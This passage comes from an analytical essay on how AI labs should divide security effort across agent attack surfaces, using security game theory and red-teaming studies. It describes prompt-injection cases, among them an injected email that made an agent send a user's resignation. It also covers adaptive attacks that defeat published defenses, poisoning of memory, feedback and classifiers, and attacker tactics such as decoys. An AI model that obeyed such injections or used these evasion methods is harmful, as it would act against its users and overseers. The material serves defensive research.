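2. Now suppose the captain announces a marshal on every flight that has one, and also on nine in eleven of the flights that don't. Passengers hear the announcement on 90% of flights, and it is true half the time. An attacker who hears it expects to gain nothing and, being indifferent, gives up. On the other 10% of flights, silence reveals that there is no marshal, the attacker strikes, and the defender loses 2. The defender's expected payoff is now −0.2.

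The defender loses less than a third as much with the same nine marshals. The attacker still expects 0.1 and therefore has no reason to ignore the captain.

The captain doesn't have to lie. Each day the defender could list eighteen flights, nine with marshals and nine without, and the captain could announce that the flight is on the list. Everybody knows that half the listed flights have a marshal, and the numbers are the same as if the captain lied.

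Announcements of this kind never help in a zero-sum game, because there is no outcome that both sides want to avoid. In the example, however, both sides are content to avoid an attack with even odds, because the defender loses twice as much from a successful attack as it gains from a capture, while the attacker's gain and loss are equal. More generally, when the attacker is inclined to attack, partial disclosure helps if the defender's loss from a successful attack divided by its gain from a capture is greater than the attacker's gain divided by its loss. When the attacker is inclined to stay away and the first ratio is lower than the second, the defender can gain by luring the attacker in, for example with a decoy machine.

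This works only if the attacker sees the list after choosing a flight. Otherwise they would board one of the two that weren't on it. *Information Disclosure as a Means to Security* (Rabinovich, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) studies messages sent before the attacker chooses, and finds that they help only if the defender also knows something else that the attacker doesn't. In its example, a ranger knows from radio tags where two rhinos are grazing each day, while a poacher knows only that the rhinos slightly prefer the lowlands. By sometimes staying vague about which kind of pasture the rhinos have chosen, the ranger can leave the poacher so unsure that on most days the trip isn't worth the risk.

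A lab has similar private knowledge in its red-team results, but it often has no good opportunity to warn an attacker before the attack. Someone who hides an instruction in a web page never hears from the lab before the agent reads it. The publisher of a malicious tool is easier to reach. When the publisher submits the tool for listing, the lab could reply that staff will inspect half the tools in its batch, and the publisher could still withdraw the tool.

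### Attackers who can stay away

Most of the attackers described so far attack some target. In an extension of the model, Bier gives the attacker an opportunity cost, K, and the attacker attacks only if the expected gain exceeds it. K includes the time and money an attack takes, the punishment that may follow, and whatever the attacker could have gained elsewhere, for example from another company's agent.

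As with the third-party tools, the best level of spending first rises with K and then falls. The table shows this for an invented case with one surface, where a success is worth 100 to the attacker and does 100 units of damage to the lab. The success probability is exp(−x/10), and the lab weighs a unit of effort the same as a unit of damage.

| Attacker's opportunity cost K | Effort needed to deter the attack | Lab's best effort | Effort plus expected damage |
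|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.1 | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| 4 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 32.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| 20 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 16.1 |
| 50 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When K is 1, deterrence would take too much effort, so the lab's best effort is 23.0, and it accepts an expected loss of 10. When K reaches about 3.7, full deterrence becomes worth the effort, and the best effort jumps to 33. As K rises further, the attacker has better alternatives, so deterrence takes less effort. If the lab didn't know the attacker's values, the rise in its best effort would be more gradual.

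Bier interprets the increase in US security spending after September 2001 in these terms. The attacks showed that al-Qaeda had a lower opportunity cost than people had believed, which moved the country from the end of the range where defense is cheap toward the part where it is expensive. Close allies are at the other extreme and spend little on defending against each other.

Publicity also matters most for deterrence. Suppose the attacker in the row where K is 20 can't see the lab's effort. If attacks never came, the lab would have no reason to spend anything, and the attacker would know it. In equilibrium the lab still spends 16.1, but the attacker strikes half the time, just often enough to make that spending worthwhile. The lab's total rises from 16.1 to 26.1 because the same spending deters much less.

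With several surfaces, partial deterrence may achieve nothing. *Securing Infrastructure Facilities* (2018) shows that to deter an attacker completely, a defender must secure every vulnerable facility in advance. In the running example, suppose the attacker values each surface as the lab does and attacks only if it expects to inflict more than 20. Manipulation is worth only 20, so it needs no protection. Bringing injection and poisoning down to 20 each takes 34.4 units, but the lab has only 30. If the lab fully secured injection and put the rest into poisoning, the attacker would attack through poisoning and expect to inflict 25. The minmax allocation lowers this to 23.2, which is still too high to deter the attacker.

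A defender without the resources to deter everyone all the time may be able to do it some of the time. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) uses this idea to explain why police alternate between heavy and light surveillance, and finds support in Belgian traffic data. Suppose drivers slow down only if they have at least a 10% chance of getting a ticket, and the police can manage only 5% on average. Spreading enforcement evenly across days deters nobody. If the police instead concentrate it on a random half of days and announce which ones, the chance on those days rises to 10% and drivers slow down. Without the announcement, drivers wouldn't know which days had enforcement, so they would expect a 5% chance every day and keep speeding.

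The method suits offenses that people can't easily postpone. A commuter has to drive today, but a thief with a working prompt injection can wait. If a lab announced a month of strict checks on payments, it might only delay the thefts.

Deterrence is also hard to measure because, as Taylor and colleagues point out, doing so would require knowing how many attacks the security discouraged. And when an attacker's best alternative is a competitor's agent, a lab that deters the attacker shifts the attack to that competitor.

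### What AI labs publish

Labs disclose much more about how their agents perform under attack than about the resources behind the defenses. When Anthropic announced its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, in August 2025, it reported an attack success rate of 23.6% over 123 test cases without its new protections and 11.2% with them. For four attack types specific to browsers, such as form fields invisible to people, the protections cut the rate from 35.7% to zero. The announcement listed site permissions, confirmation prompts and classifiers among the defenses, but it didn't describe the classifiers in enough detail to rebuild them or give the number of people who had worked on each defense.

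Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, have public rules and prices. Google's program for AI products, launched in October 2025, offered up to $20,000 before bonuses for an attack that makes a flagship product take harmful actions on a user's account, and up to $15,000 for one that extracts sensitive data. OpenAI raised its top reward for exceptional security findings from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025. From a price list like Google's, attackers can roughly infer which kinds of damage the company fears most. Bier's publicity result assumes that attackers make no inferences of this kind.

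No major lab appears to publish how it divides engineers, compute or red-team time among attack surfaces. Outsiders can't work out the division from the success rates either, because a surface can get the most effort and still have a high rate, as poisoning did in the running example.

This omission matters less than it seems for steering and deterrence, because attackers in Bier's model respond to the probability of success and don't need the staffing figures. A lab that publishes reliable attack success rates for every surface therefore gives attackers the information that influences them, and it can keep its budget private, as the police station with plainclothes officers did. Publishing a single overall rate, or results for injection alone, isn't enough, because attackers would still have to guess how the surfaces compare.

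Publishing a table of success rates lets outsiders check the defenses, though attackers can also use it to choose where to start. Researchers can repeat the tests with stronger attacks and find out whether a reassuring figure came from weak ones. A determined attacker can run thousands of attacks to find out what works, but most customers can't, so published rates help them decide which tasks to give an agent. Outside checks also make the announcement believable, and it can't steer or deter anyone who doesn't believe it.

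A lab can get much of this benefit without revealing an unfixed weakness to attackers if it shares bad results with outside testers first and publishes them after the repair. Delaying publication doesn't help with a surface that barely responds to hardening, because there is no repair to wait for. The lab must then tell both users and attackers about the weakness or tell neither. If attackers are likely to find it anyway, users have more to lose from not being told.

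## The case for waiting and responding to attacks

The plans so far mostly require a lab to guess what attackers want before they arrive. A lab can instead learn what they want from their attacks, by holding some effort back and moving it to where they strike. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) proved that a gradual version of this strategy does almost as well over many attacks as the best fixed division of effort, even one chosen with full knowledge of the system. Their result challenges security experts who, as they often do, dismiss reacting to attacks as chasing the last bug.

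### A rule that follows the attacks

In this model, defensive effort raises the attacker's cost, whereas in the running example it lowers the chance that an attack succeeds. The cost of attacking a surface is the effort spent defending it divided by its width. Barth and colleagues compare a wide surface to a wide hallway, which takes more bricks to wall off to a given height. The attacker's profit is the gain from the attack minus its cost. In each round, the defender divides a fixed budget among the surfaces, the attacker sees the division and attacks, and the defender then learns which route the attacker used.

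The defender gives every surface a weight and divides the budget in proportion to the weights. After each attack, it multiplies the attacked surface's weight by a factor, here two. Suppose a lab has 30 units of budget and three surfaces of width 1, and the attacker gains 40 from prompt injection, 30 from poisoning and 20 from manipulation. The lab doesn't know these gains, so it starts by splitting the budget equally.

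| Round | Effort on injection, poisoning, manipulation | Attacker's profit from each | Attacker chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 10, 10 | 30, 20, 10 | Injection |
| 2 | 15, 7.5, 7.5 | 25, 22.5, 12.5 | Injection |
| 3 | 20, 5, 5 | 20, 25, 15 | Poisoning |
| 4 | 17.1, 8.6, 4.3 | 22.9, 21.4, 15.7 | Injection |

After two attacks through injection, the weights are 4, 1 and 1, so injection gets two thirds of the budget. Poisoning is now the better target, so the attacker switches to it and its weight doubles in turn. After seven attacks, the lab has 19.2 units on injection, 9.6 on poisoning and 1.2 on manipulation. A lab that knew the attacker's gains would choose the minmax allocation of 20 units on injection, 10 on poisoning and 0 on manipulation, which leaves the attacker a profit of 20 on every surface.

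Because the rule keeps updating, each time attackers switch surfaces the lab learns something more about what they want.

Doubling is too large a step for the division to settle. Effort on injection keeps swinging between about 20 and 24 units, and the attacker's average profit stays near 22. Barth and colleagues therefore bring the factor closer to 1 as attacks accumulate. They prove that after T attacks, the attacker's average profit exceeds what the same attacks would have earned against any fixed division by at most

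B × √(ln n / 2T) + B × (ln n + 1) / T,

where B is the budget and n is the number of surfaces, all of width 1. With 30 units and three surfaces, the excess is at most 2.9 after 100 attacks and 0.8 after 1,000. With three hundred surfaces, the limit after 1,000 attacks is still only 1.8. The result holds for any sequence of attacks, and even if the lab doesn't know that a surface exists until somebody attacks through it.

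A second theorem covers attackers who care about the ratio of their gain to their cost. Over time, this ratio also gets arbitrarily close to the lowest that any fixed division of effort could achieve. For three surfaces, the proof guarantees a ratio within 10% of the lowest after about 100,000 attacks. Convergence may be much faster in practice, but because the guarantee requires so many attacks, it is more relevant to automated attacks on a popular agent than to a few targeted ones.

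Waiting helps most when the lab knows little about attackers. Suppose all the value lies behind one of ten routes that look identical. If the lab splits its budget equally, the attacker's return is ten times what it would be against a defender who knew the right route. A lab that waits learns the right route from the attacks, and it spends little on defending against attacks that never come.

These results hold only if no single attack is catastrophic and the defender can see the attacks and move its budget without penalty. A lab can reassign compute quickly, but a specialist in web attacks may need months to become useful against attacks on training data. The theorems also bound the attacker's profit, which may differ from the lab's loss.

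### When it pays to leave surfaces open

Böhme and Moore (2010) give a reason to start with fewer defenses than seem necessary. In their "iterated weakest link" model, a defender faces 25 possible threats. The defender knows the price of each defense but knows only roughly what each attack costs the attacker. The attacker knows these costs exactly and uses the cheapest attack available if it is profitable. The defender can then block that attack, and the attacker looks for the next one.

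The table compares a defender who must buy all defenses at the start with one who can add more after attacks. A higher uncertainty value means the true costs of attack can differ more from the defender's estimates.

| Uncertainty | Defenses bought, one chance only | Rounds with an attack | Initial defenses, more allowed later | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
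| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

With no uncertainty, eleven defenses make every remaining attack unprofitable. With a little uncertainty, a defender who can buy only once adds an extra defense as insurance, while a defender who can wait buys two fewer and relies on attacks to reveal what is missing. At an uncertainty of 1, waiting leads to more than twice as many attacks, but the return on security spending rises from 31.2% to 52.8% because less of the money goes to unnecessary defenses. When uncertainty is high, a defender who can buy only once doesn't know what to protect and gives up, while one who can wait still buys a few defenses at the start.

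Something similar happened when British banks replaced signatures with PINs. Fraud in shops fell, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases made without the card present rose sharply. The banks hadn't foreseen how quickly criminals would switch, and many later introduced devices that check the PIN for online payments too.

The table assumes a loss of $25,000 per attack, but the case for waiting depends on the size of the loss. Suppose, as an invented example, that one of five surfaces has a serious flaw, the lab does not know which, and repairing a surface takes 10 units of effort. The lab weighs a unit of effort the same as a unit of damage. Repairing all five surfaces takes 50 units. Waiting for an attack and then repairing the right surface takes 10 units plus the loss, so waiting is better if the loss is below 40. With only two candidate surfaces, the loss has to be below 10.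 If the lab is 80% sure which of the two has the flaw, it should wait if the loss would be below 2.5, repair both if it would be above 40, and otherwise repair the likelier one immediately and leave the other.

The loss from waiting includes all the damage done before the repair is ready, so the speed of repair matters too. If attackers do one unit of damage an hour, a lab with five candidate surfaces should wait when a repair takes 20 hours, but repair all five in advance when it takes 60.

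Two extensions give reasons to spend more before the first attack. Böhme and Moore found that when defenses need a large initial investment, a moderately uncertain defender should buy more of them at the start. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) adds a stage of secure engineering before release, which raises the attacker's costs and reduces the defender's uncertainty. Red-teaming can reduce a lab's uncertainty in the same way, so the lab has less to gain from waiting.

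The model includes only the defender's own losses. When an attacker takes over an agent, the user suffers much of the damage, so a lab may be willing to wait longer than its users would like.

### Find-and-fix cycles at AI companies

An AI lab can learn a lot from a single attack because a language model can generate many variations of it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. They took one successful example of each of several jailbreak strategies, had a language model attempt 1,000 variations per strategy, and trained a classifier on the results to screen incoming prompts. The attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks using the same strategies, and by more than 15 for modified versions of those strategies. The average success rate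 across both sets was about 1.3% with the variations and 12% without them.

The experiment used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o. The researchers also prepared the modified attacks in advance, so no attacker could study the new classifier. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has nevertheless put the method into production as part of its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards.

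OpenAI applies a similar idea to prompt injection. When it launched Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had built systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published that December, describes a fuller cycle:

1. A language model trained as an attacker proposes an injection.
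2. A simulator runs the agent on it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions, which the attacker uses to revise the injection.
3. When the attacker finds a new class of successful attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it, giving priority to attacks that still work. It also uses the results to improve monitoring and other safeguards.

In one test, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the CEO instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on attacks found this way and released it to all Atlas users.

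As in the rule of Barth and colleagues, effort goes where attacks succeed, but most of the attackers here are the lab's own, so no user has to suffer the first loss. The cycle can therefore address attacks that would be too damaging to wait for, as long as the lab's attacker finds the method before an outsider does. OpenAI can also feed it techniques seen in real attacks. The Hacker News (2026) reported that by July 2026 the company was using an automated red-teamer called GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, and that its earlier models were highly vulnerable to GPT-Red's injections. Outside testers can also supply attacks, as in July 2025, when OpenAI worked with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to find and fix vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent.

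OpenAI's account of the Atlas cycle doesn't give the time from discovery to fix, but *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does for a small classifier that the Chinese company Sangfor sells to screen conversations with language models. An automated system closes a new gap in the classifier in 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, whereas the company's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours. Generating about 4,000 training examples takes five hours, checking them three, and training six, though some threats need another eight hours of training. Between April and June 2026 the system closed 14 of 15 new gaps. Staff took over the other, an attack in a language with little training data, after the system failed on it twice.

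If attackers did one unit of damage an hour, as in the five-surface example, this improvement would make waiting the better choice. But the repair times are measured from when Sangfor's staff begin confirming a threat, and attackers may have been using it for days by then. When the system looks for unknown kinds of harmful content, it alerts staff only after at least 30 similar conversations have arrived. It also handles only single requests and single exchanges, so its repair times may not carry over to agents that work through long tasks.

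### Where waiting fails

If an attack empties a company's accounts, the lab has no later rounds in which to use what it learned. Barth and colleagues accept that reactive security is unsuitable for catastrophic attacks, and Peng and colleagues warn against relying on it alone when a single harmful output can do great damage. If the lab discovers surfaces only through attacks, the first attacker on each one meets no defense. A lab can sometimes make the first loss bearable by limiting what the agent may do. It could wait to see how thieves attack a shopping agent that can spend $50 a day, but not one with unlimited access to a bank account.

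Poisoning may not produce visible evidence until long after the attack. Suppose attackers plant ten false records a month in an agent's memory, and each record does its damage three months later. When the lab sees the first loss, about thirty records are already in storage, and hardening the memory against new ones does not stop those from doing damage. Under the reactive rule, the lab has also spent those three months moving effort away from memory and toward surfaces where attacks were visible.

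Some attacks are never detected, and the rule gradually moves effort away from the surfaces they use. In the example with 30 units, manipulation's share fell from 10 units to 1.2 in seven rounds because the lab saw no attacks there. If attackers had also been using manipulation unnoticed, the rule would have made their work easier.

Ming and colleagues found a similar weakness in AdaptiveGuard, a competing system that retrains only when incoming prompts look unusual. It never reacted to two of six new threats, both of them misinformation written in ordinary language. On one of these, it scored 19 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed threats and false alarms, while Sangfor's classifier reached 99 after retraining. Sangfor learns of such gaps mainly from customer reports. Manipulation of an agent also uses ordinary language, but a user who receives a slightly biased product recommendation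 may never notice the bias and so never report it.

An attacker might also hold back their best method, or use weak attacks to draw effort away from it. Such decoys are a poor strategy when the same gains are available in every round. In the example, three decoy attacks through manipulation would earn 15 in total and leave only 3 units on injection, so a fourth attack through injection would earn 37. The attacker would make 52 over the four rounds, compared with 103 from choosing the best target each time. Decoys become worthwhile when one success is worth far more than the rest. It also makes sense to save a method for a valuable target if it will work only until the lab notices it, and the lab could not anticipate that attack from its records of earlier ones.

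Finally, attackers can target the learning process. Huang and colleagues show that they can corrupt the examples a rapid-response classifier learns from, making it block harmless requests or let later attacks through. Sangfor's system retrains only after a person has confirmed the threat, and Ming and colleagues accept the delay partly because this check makes the system harder to poison.

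## Can red-teaming find the weakest surface?

The rules for dividing hardening effort all start from an estimate of the remaining loss on each surface. A lab can partly work out the damage L from what the agent can access. The success probability is harder to estimate because it may depend on attacks nobody has tried yet. The usual method is to run a collection of attacks and count how many succeed, which badly underestimates the probability if real attackers use stronger ones.

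### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A static test uses a fixed list of attacks, often ones that worked on older models. In an adaptive test, the attacker revises each attempt based on how earlier ones failed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defenses against prompt injections and jailbreaks. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

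Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere used four methods to search for attacks. For each defense, they chose the methods they thought most likely to work.

- Gradient search uses the model's internal calculations to find which changes to the text make the attacker's target output more likely.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks. The model gets five attempts per session, sees the response to each, and learns from the scores.
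- Evolutionary search keeps a pool of promising attempts. One language model rewrites them and another scores the results from 1 to 10.
- Human attackers competed for $20,000 in prizes in an online contest with more than 500 participants.

Some of the 12 defenses only change the prompt. Spotlighting, for example, marks off trusted text with special symbols. On one model with Spotlighting, static attacks succeeded in 1% of AgentDojo scenarios, but evolutionary search succeeded in 99%. Other defenses train the model on known attacks. For one of these, MetaSecAlign, the developers had reported a 2% attack success rate, but the search reached 96%. PIGuard, the most resistant of four filters, let attacks through in 71% of scenarios with Gemini 2.5 Pro and cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

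MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs. The search succeeded in 95% of scenarios with full knowledge of this design and in 76% without any information about it, so keeping the design secret helped but was far from enough.

Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar systems because an agent that sets its plan before reading any outside content would have stopped the attack in most of their scenarios. Their results are therefore evidence against defenses that rely on the model or a filter to recognize an attack, not against limits on what the agent may do.

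Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, had already found the same pattern with eight defenses, 100 test cases and two small models. Fixed injections succeeded in 9% of cases against an undefended agent built on Llama3-8B and 56% against one built on Vicuna-7B. Training the Vicuna agent on examples of attacks reduced its rate to 12%. By these figures, the undefended Llama agent looks safer than the defended Vicuna agent. But adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defense on both agents.

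One of the eight defenses, a trained detector, caught 61% of the fixed injections. It caught only 1% of the adaptive ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent. The adaptive attackers had full access to the weights of the model and the detector, which outsiders don't have for most commercial agents, so these rates are closer to a worst case than to a prediction of how the detector would perform in practice.

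### What a ranking from static tests is worth

Even if static tests understate every success rate, they might still rank the surfaces correctly. Nasr and colleagues published enough figures to check this for one surface. They tested four models, each with no defense and with each of seven defenses in turn, for 32 combinations. The table groups these by static success rate. The adaptive rate is the share of scenarios in which evolutionary search found a working injection within 800 attempts.

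| Static success rate | Combinations | Lowest adaptive rate | Average adaptive rate | Highest adaptive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 47% | 69% | 89% |
| 1–6% | 7 | 61% | 89% | 99% |
| 15–35% | 13 | 82% | 95% | 100% |

The order has some meaning, because every combination with a high static rate was very weak. A lab can therefore act on a bad static result, but a good one is much less informative. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static rate was 0% behind MELON and 28% behind Google's Model Armor filter, but the adaptive rates were 89% and 90%. With GPT-5 Mini, the static rate was zero in all eight combinations, so static testing couldn't rank them, while the adaptive rates ranged from 47% to 81%. This problem gets worse as models improve. GPT-5.5, for example, resisted every fixed injection in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues.

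If nearly everything breaks eventually, the effort needed to break it may be a better basis for ranking. The median number of attempts before the first success was 13 for undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and 14 with Spotlighting, so that defense barely slowed the attacker. The median was 110 for GPT-5 Mini with MELON. These medians leave out scenarios where the search failed, so they understate the difficulty of breaking the stronger combinations of model and defense.

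Comparing surfaces is harder still, because the tests differ in strength. Prompt injection has public benchmarks and several automated attackers, while many other attacks have no standard benchmark, so a surface can look safe either because it is well defended or because nobody has attacked it competently.

In the running example, an uneven comparison leaves the lab worse off than if it had not tested at all. Suppose the lab starts with 10 units on each surface, where injections really succeed 37% of the time. A static test finds a rate of 5%, while the tests of poisoning and manipulation are accurate. The lab concludes that injection is easy to protect against, with a c of 3.3 instead of 10, and recalculates the minmax allocation. It now puts 6.0 units on injection, 22.1 on poisoning and 1.9 on manipulation, and expects a worst loss of 16.6. An adaptive attacker can actually inflict a loss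 of 54.9 through injection, compared with a worst loss of 36.8 under the original equal split.

### People, automated search and scoring

The contest and the evolutionary search overlapped on 29 scenarios. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favors the people, since hundreds of them could try each scenario while the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, one succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

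A lab can therefore run automated search on every surface with little effort, but it shouldn't move on from a surface where the search finds few attacks, because that is where skilled people are most likely to find ones it missed. The contestants didn't know which defense they were facing, or whether there was one, so a lab's own testers should do better if they have the full design.

The contest also shows that the definition of attack success rate matters. Against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded, yet people still beat the challenge. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 44% of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting and 29% without it. The higher rate with Spotlighting probably reflects who submitted what, so it isn't good evidence that the defense helped attackers. The share of submissions that succeed matters when an attacker gets one try, but when an attacker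 can keep trying, the lab needs to know whether anyone got through.

Scoring mistakes can distort the ranking too. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an automated red-teaming tool that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. Simple scorers that look for certain words recognize about 90% of real successes but also count about 30% of harmless responses as successes. If the true success rate is π, the share of reported successes that are real is

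0.9π / (0.9π + 0.3(1 − π)).

If 5% of attacks truly succeed, the measured rate is 33%, and only 14% of reported successes are real. This matters most when scoring differs between surfaces. A test can check fairly reliably whether an injection made the agent send a particular email, but judging whether a page biased the agent takes interpretation, and a lab may leave that to a crude scorer. Manipulation could then appear more than six times as bad as injection even if both had a true rate of 5%.

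Adaptive attackers can also exploit a scorer. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking model learned to repeat a string many times so that the target would echo it. This earned a high score but showed nothing about the defense. Nasr and colleagues manually checked every attack they reported.

### Dividing the red team's attempts

A red team has a limited number of attempts to divide, just as defenders have limited effort. *RedTWIZ* (2025), which describes an automated attacker built for a tournament, treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must balance trying slot machines with unknown payouts against playing the best one so far. The simplest plan cycles through all attack strategies equally. Another, epsilon-greedy, usually picks the strategy with the best record and occasionally picks one at random. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM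 Red-Teaming* (2026) studies a similar choice for a fixed library of jailbreaks, and also accounts for the resources used to decide which one to run next.

These methods suit a team that wants to find as many failures as possible, as in the find-and-fix cycles at AI companies, but are less suitable for comparing surfaces. *CART* (2026) describes another adaptive red-teaming system, which concentrates on productive weaknesses, and warns that the system's counts therefore don't estimate how common failures are in deployment. If a team reports 80 successful injections and 5 successful poisonings, the difference may only mean that the team stopped attempting poisoning after the first week.

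Success rates are also estimated less reliably for strategies that are rarely tried. In the *RedTWIZ* experiments, four planning methods gave one strategy 36, 29, 27 and 7 attempts against the same model, with measured success rates of 83%, 83%, 81% and 57% respectively. If the true rate were 82%, seven attempts would produce a result as low as 57% about one time in nine.

The number of tests a lab needs depends on how large a difference it has to detect. Under the minmax allocation in the running example, attacks succeed 23% of the time through injection and 46% through poisoning. About 30 independent scenarios per surface are usually enough to tell those rates apart. Telling 5% from 6% takes about 4,000 per surface, but if successful attacks through either surface do similar damage, confusing the two rates will hardly affect the allocation. A lab should concentrate its tests where the results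 could change its allocation.

### Paying for information

*Optimal Information Security Investment with Penetration Testing* (Böhme and Félegyházi, 2010) models the monetary value of this kind of knowledge. It adds penetration tests, which are authorized attacks on a company's own systems, to Böhme and Moore's "iterated weakest link" model, in which an uncertain defender learns from each attack what to protect next. Before each round's attack, the defender can also pay for a test that has some probability of revealing the weakest unprotected link.

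Suppose the system has ten weak links and the defender has protected none of them. In the paper's main numerical case, each attack causes a loss of 25, each test costs 0.5 and always succeeds, and protecting a link costs 1 per round.

1. Without tests, the defender suffers ten attacks and learns about one link from each.
2. With a test in every round, it learns about two links per round and suffers only five attacks, which saves 125.
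3. The five tests cost 2.5. Because the defender finds the links sooner, it also pays 30 more for protection over the ten rounds. The net gain is 92.5.

Böhme and Félegyházi prove that a defender who starts testing should continue until no profitable attack remains. The defender would have to protect each link eventually, so a test mainly brings that spending forward. As fewer links remain, an attack would have revealed the same link sooner, so protecting it early adds less spending, while the avoided loss stays at 25. So if one test is worthwhile, the next is even more so. They cite practitioners' complaints that managers often stop after one round of testing because finding some problems gives them a false sense of security.

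A defender that can test should also buy less protection at the start, since it can find out more cheaply what it needs. Testing raises the return on security spending by as much as 50 percentage points in their examples. This gain first rises with uncertainty, because there is more to learn, and later falls. When uncertainty is very high, even a defender that doesn't test buys no initial protection and waits for attacks, so testing no longer saves it from buying the wrong defenses.

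In the model, a test either finds the true weakest link or finds nothing, but a static test of an AI agent can give a clear but wrong answer about which surface is weakest. The model also treats protection as always effective, whereas hardening an agent only lowers the odds of a successful attack. Böhme and Félegyházi acknowledge that their attacker isn't a strategic player, that the weak links never change, and that they hadn't compared the model with industry data. The rule about continuing until the system is secure doesn't apply directly to an agent that may never be secure.

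### What a test is worth in the running example

Suppose poisoning would really cause damage of 100, not 50. The lab doesn't know this and uses the old minmax allocation of 14.6 units on injection and 15.4 on poisoning. The remaining loss on poisoning is then 46.3. A lab that knew the true damage would put 10 units on injection and 20 on poisoning, which would lower the worst loss to 36.8.

A lab that knew the true damage for certain could reach a worst loss of 46.3 with only 23.1 of its 30 units. That knowledge would therefore be worth up to 6.9 units, nearly a quarter of the budget.

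But the test is worth that much only if the result is bad. The test may instead show that the damage is 50 after all, in which case the lab keeps its allocation and gains nothing. The table shows what a perfectly accurate test is worth before the lab knows the result, if the lab would otherwise choose the allocation with the lowest expected worst loss.

| Chance that the damage is 100 | Expected loss without the test | Expected loss with a free test | Most the lab should pay, in units of effort |
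|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.5 | 24.5 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 27.8 | 25.9 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 34.8 | 30.0 | 4.4 |
| 90% | 36.8 | 35.4 | 1.1 |

The value is highest, at about 4.6 units, when the chance is slightly above half. At 90%, the lab should already act as if the damage were 100, so the test would probably only confirm its decision.

Real tests can also be wrong. In the row where the chance is 20%, suppose the red team's verdict is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. If it reports damage of 100, the chance that this is correct rises only to 50%. The lab should keep the old allocation until the chance exceeds 50%, so neither result would change its decision and the test is worth nothing. If the verdict is right 90% of the time, the test is worth 0.7 units, a third of the value of a perfect one. A lab may therefore do better to run one strong test than several weak ones that tend to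 make the same mistakes.

Surfaces that receive no hardening can still deserve testing. The minmax allocation leaves manipulation undefended, so if its true damage were 30 instead of 20, attackers would switch to it and inflict 30. A lab that knew this would move 1.9 units there and reduce the worst loss to 24.7. It could match the uninformed lab's worst loss with only 22.3 units in total, so the knowledge is worth up to 7.7 units, slightly more than learning that poisoning does twice as much damage as expected. Learning that manipulation does even less damage than the lab thought would not change the allocation.

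### Random audits of feedback and evaluations

*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo et al., 2026) proposes using Stackelberg security games, the models used to plan airport patrols in Los Angeles, to decide what to check. The paper contains no experiments.

One proposed use is auditing training feedback. Many developers train models on people's judgments of which answers are better, and some of those people may be trying to corrupt the model. Earlier research that Kim and colleagues cite found that poisoning 1–5% of such data can noticeably change a model's behavior. A lab can't recheck every judgment, so it would commit to auditing at random, checking the most influential data more often. Annotators might learn which kinds of data the lab tends to recheck, so a policy that works even if they know the odds is safer.

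The game could also be used to assign evaluators to domains such as coding, medicine and law. Errors may be more common in coding but more harmful in medicine, and human experts and weaker language models differ in cost and skill. The game would determine how much evaluation each domain gets, and the evaluators would then red-team within their domains. Kim and colleagues also suggest using the game to choose which model to deploy for each task.

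They list several difficulties.

- To set the payoffs for auditing, a lab has to estimate how much each piece of data affects the model's behavior, despite noise, changes in the data and collusion between annotators.
- Attackers may see only part of the audit policy, and the standard games assume a stronger attacker than many labs face.
- The payoffs for evaluation should reflect rare, severe failures and not the average error, and both models and attackers keep changing.
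- Human reviewers, weaker models and automated tests make different kinds of mistakes, and no common method exists for representing them in one game.
- Many tasks combine several steps, so they don't divide neatly into separate targets.
- A lab has few records of real attacks from which to learn how attackers choose.

The evaluation proposal is somewhat circular, because the game requires estimates of each domain's risk to determine where to look for risks. A lab could start with rough guesses and update them as results arrive. Randomizing is also more useful in the audit case, because a dishonest annotator can avoid predictable checks, while accidental failures in medical answers don't depend on whether the test schedule is public.

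### When to stop testing a surface

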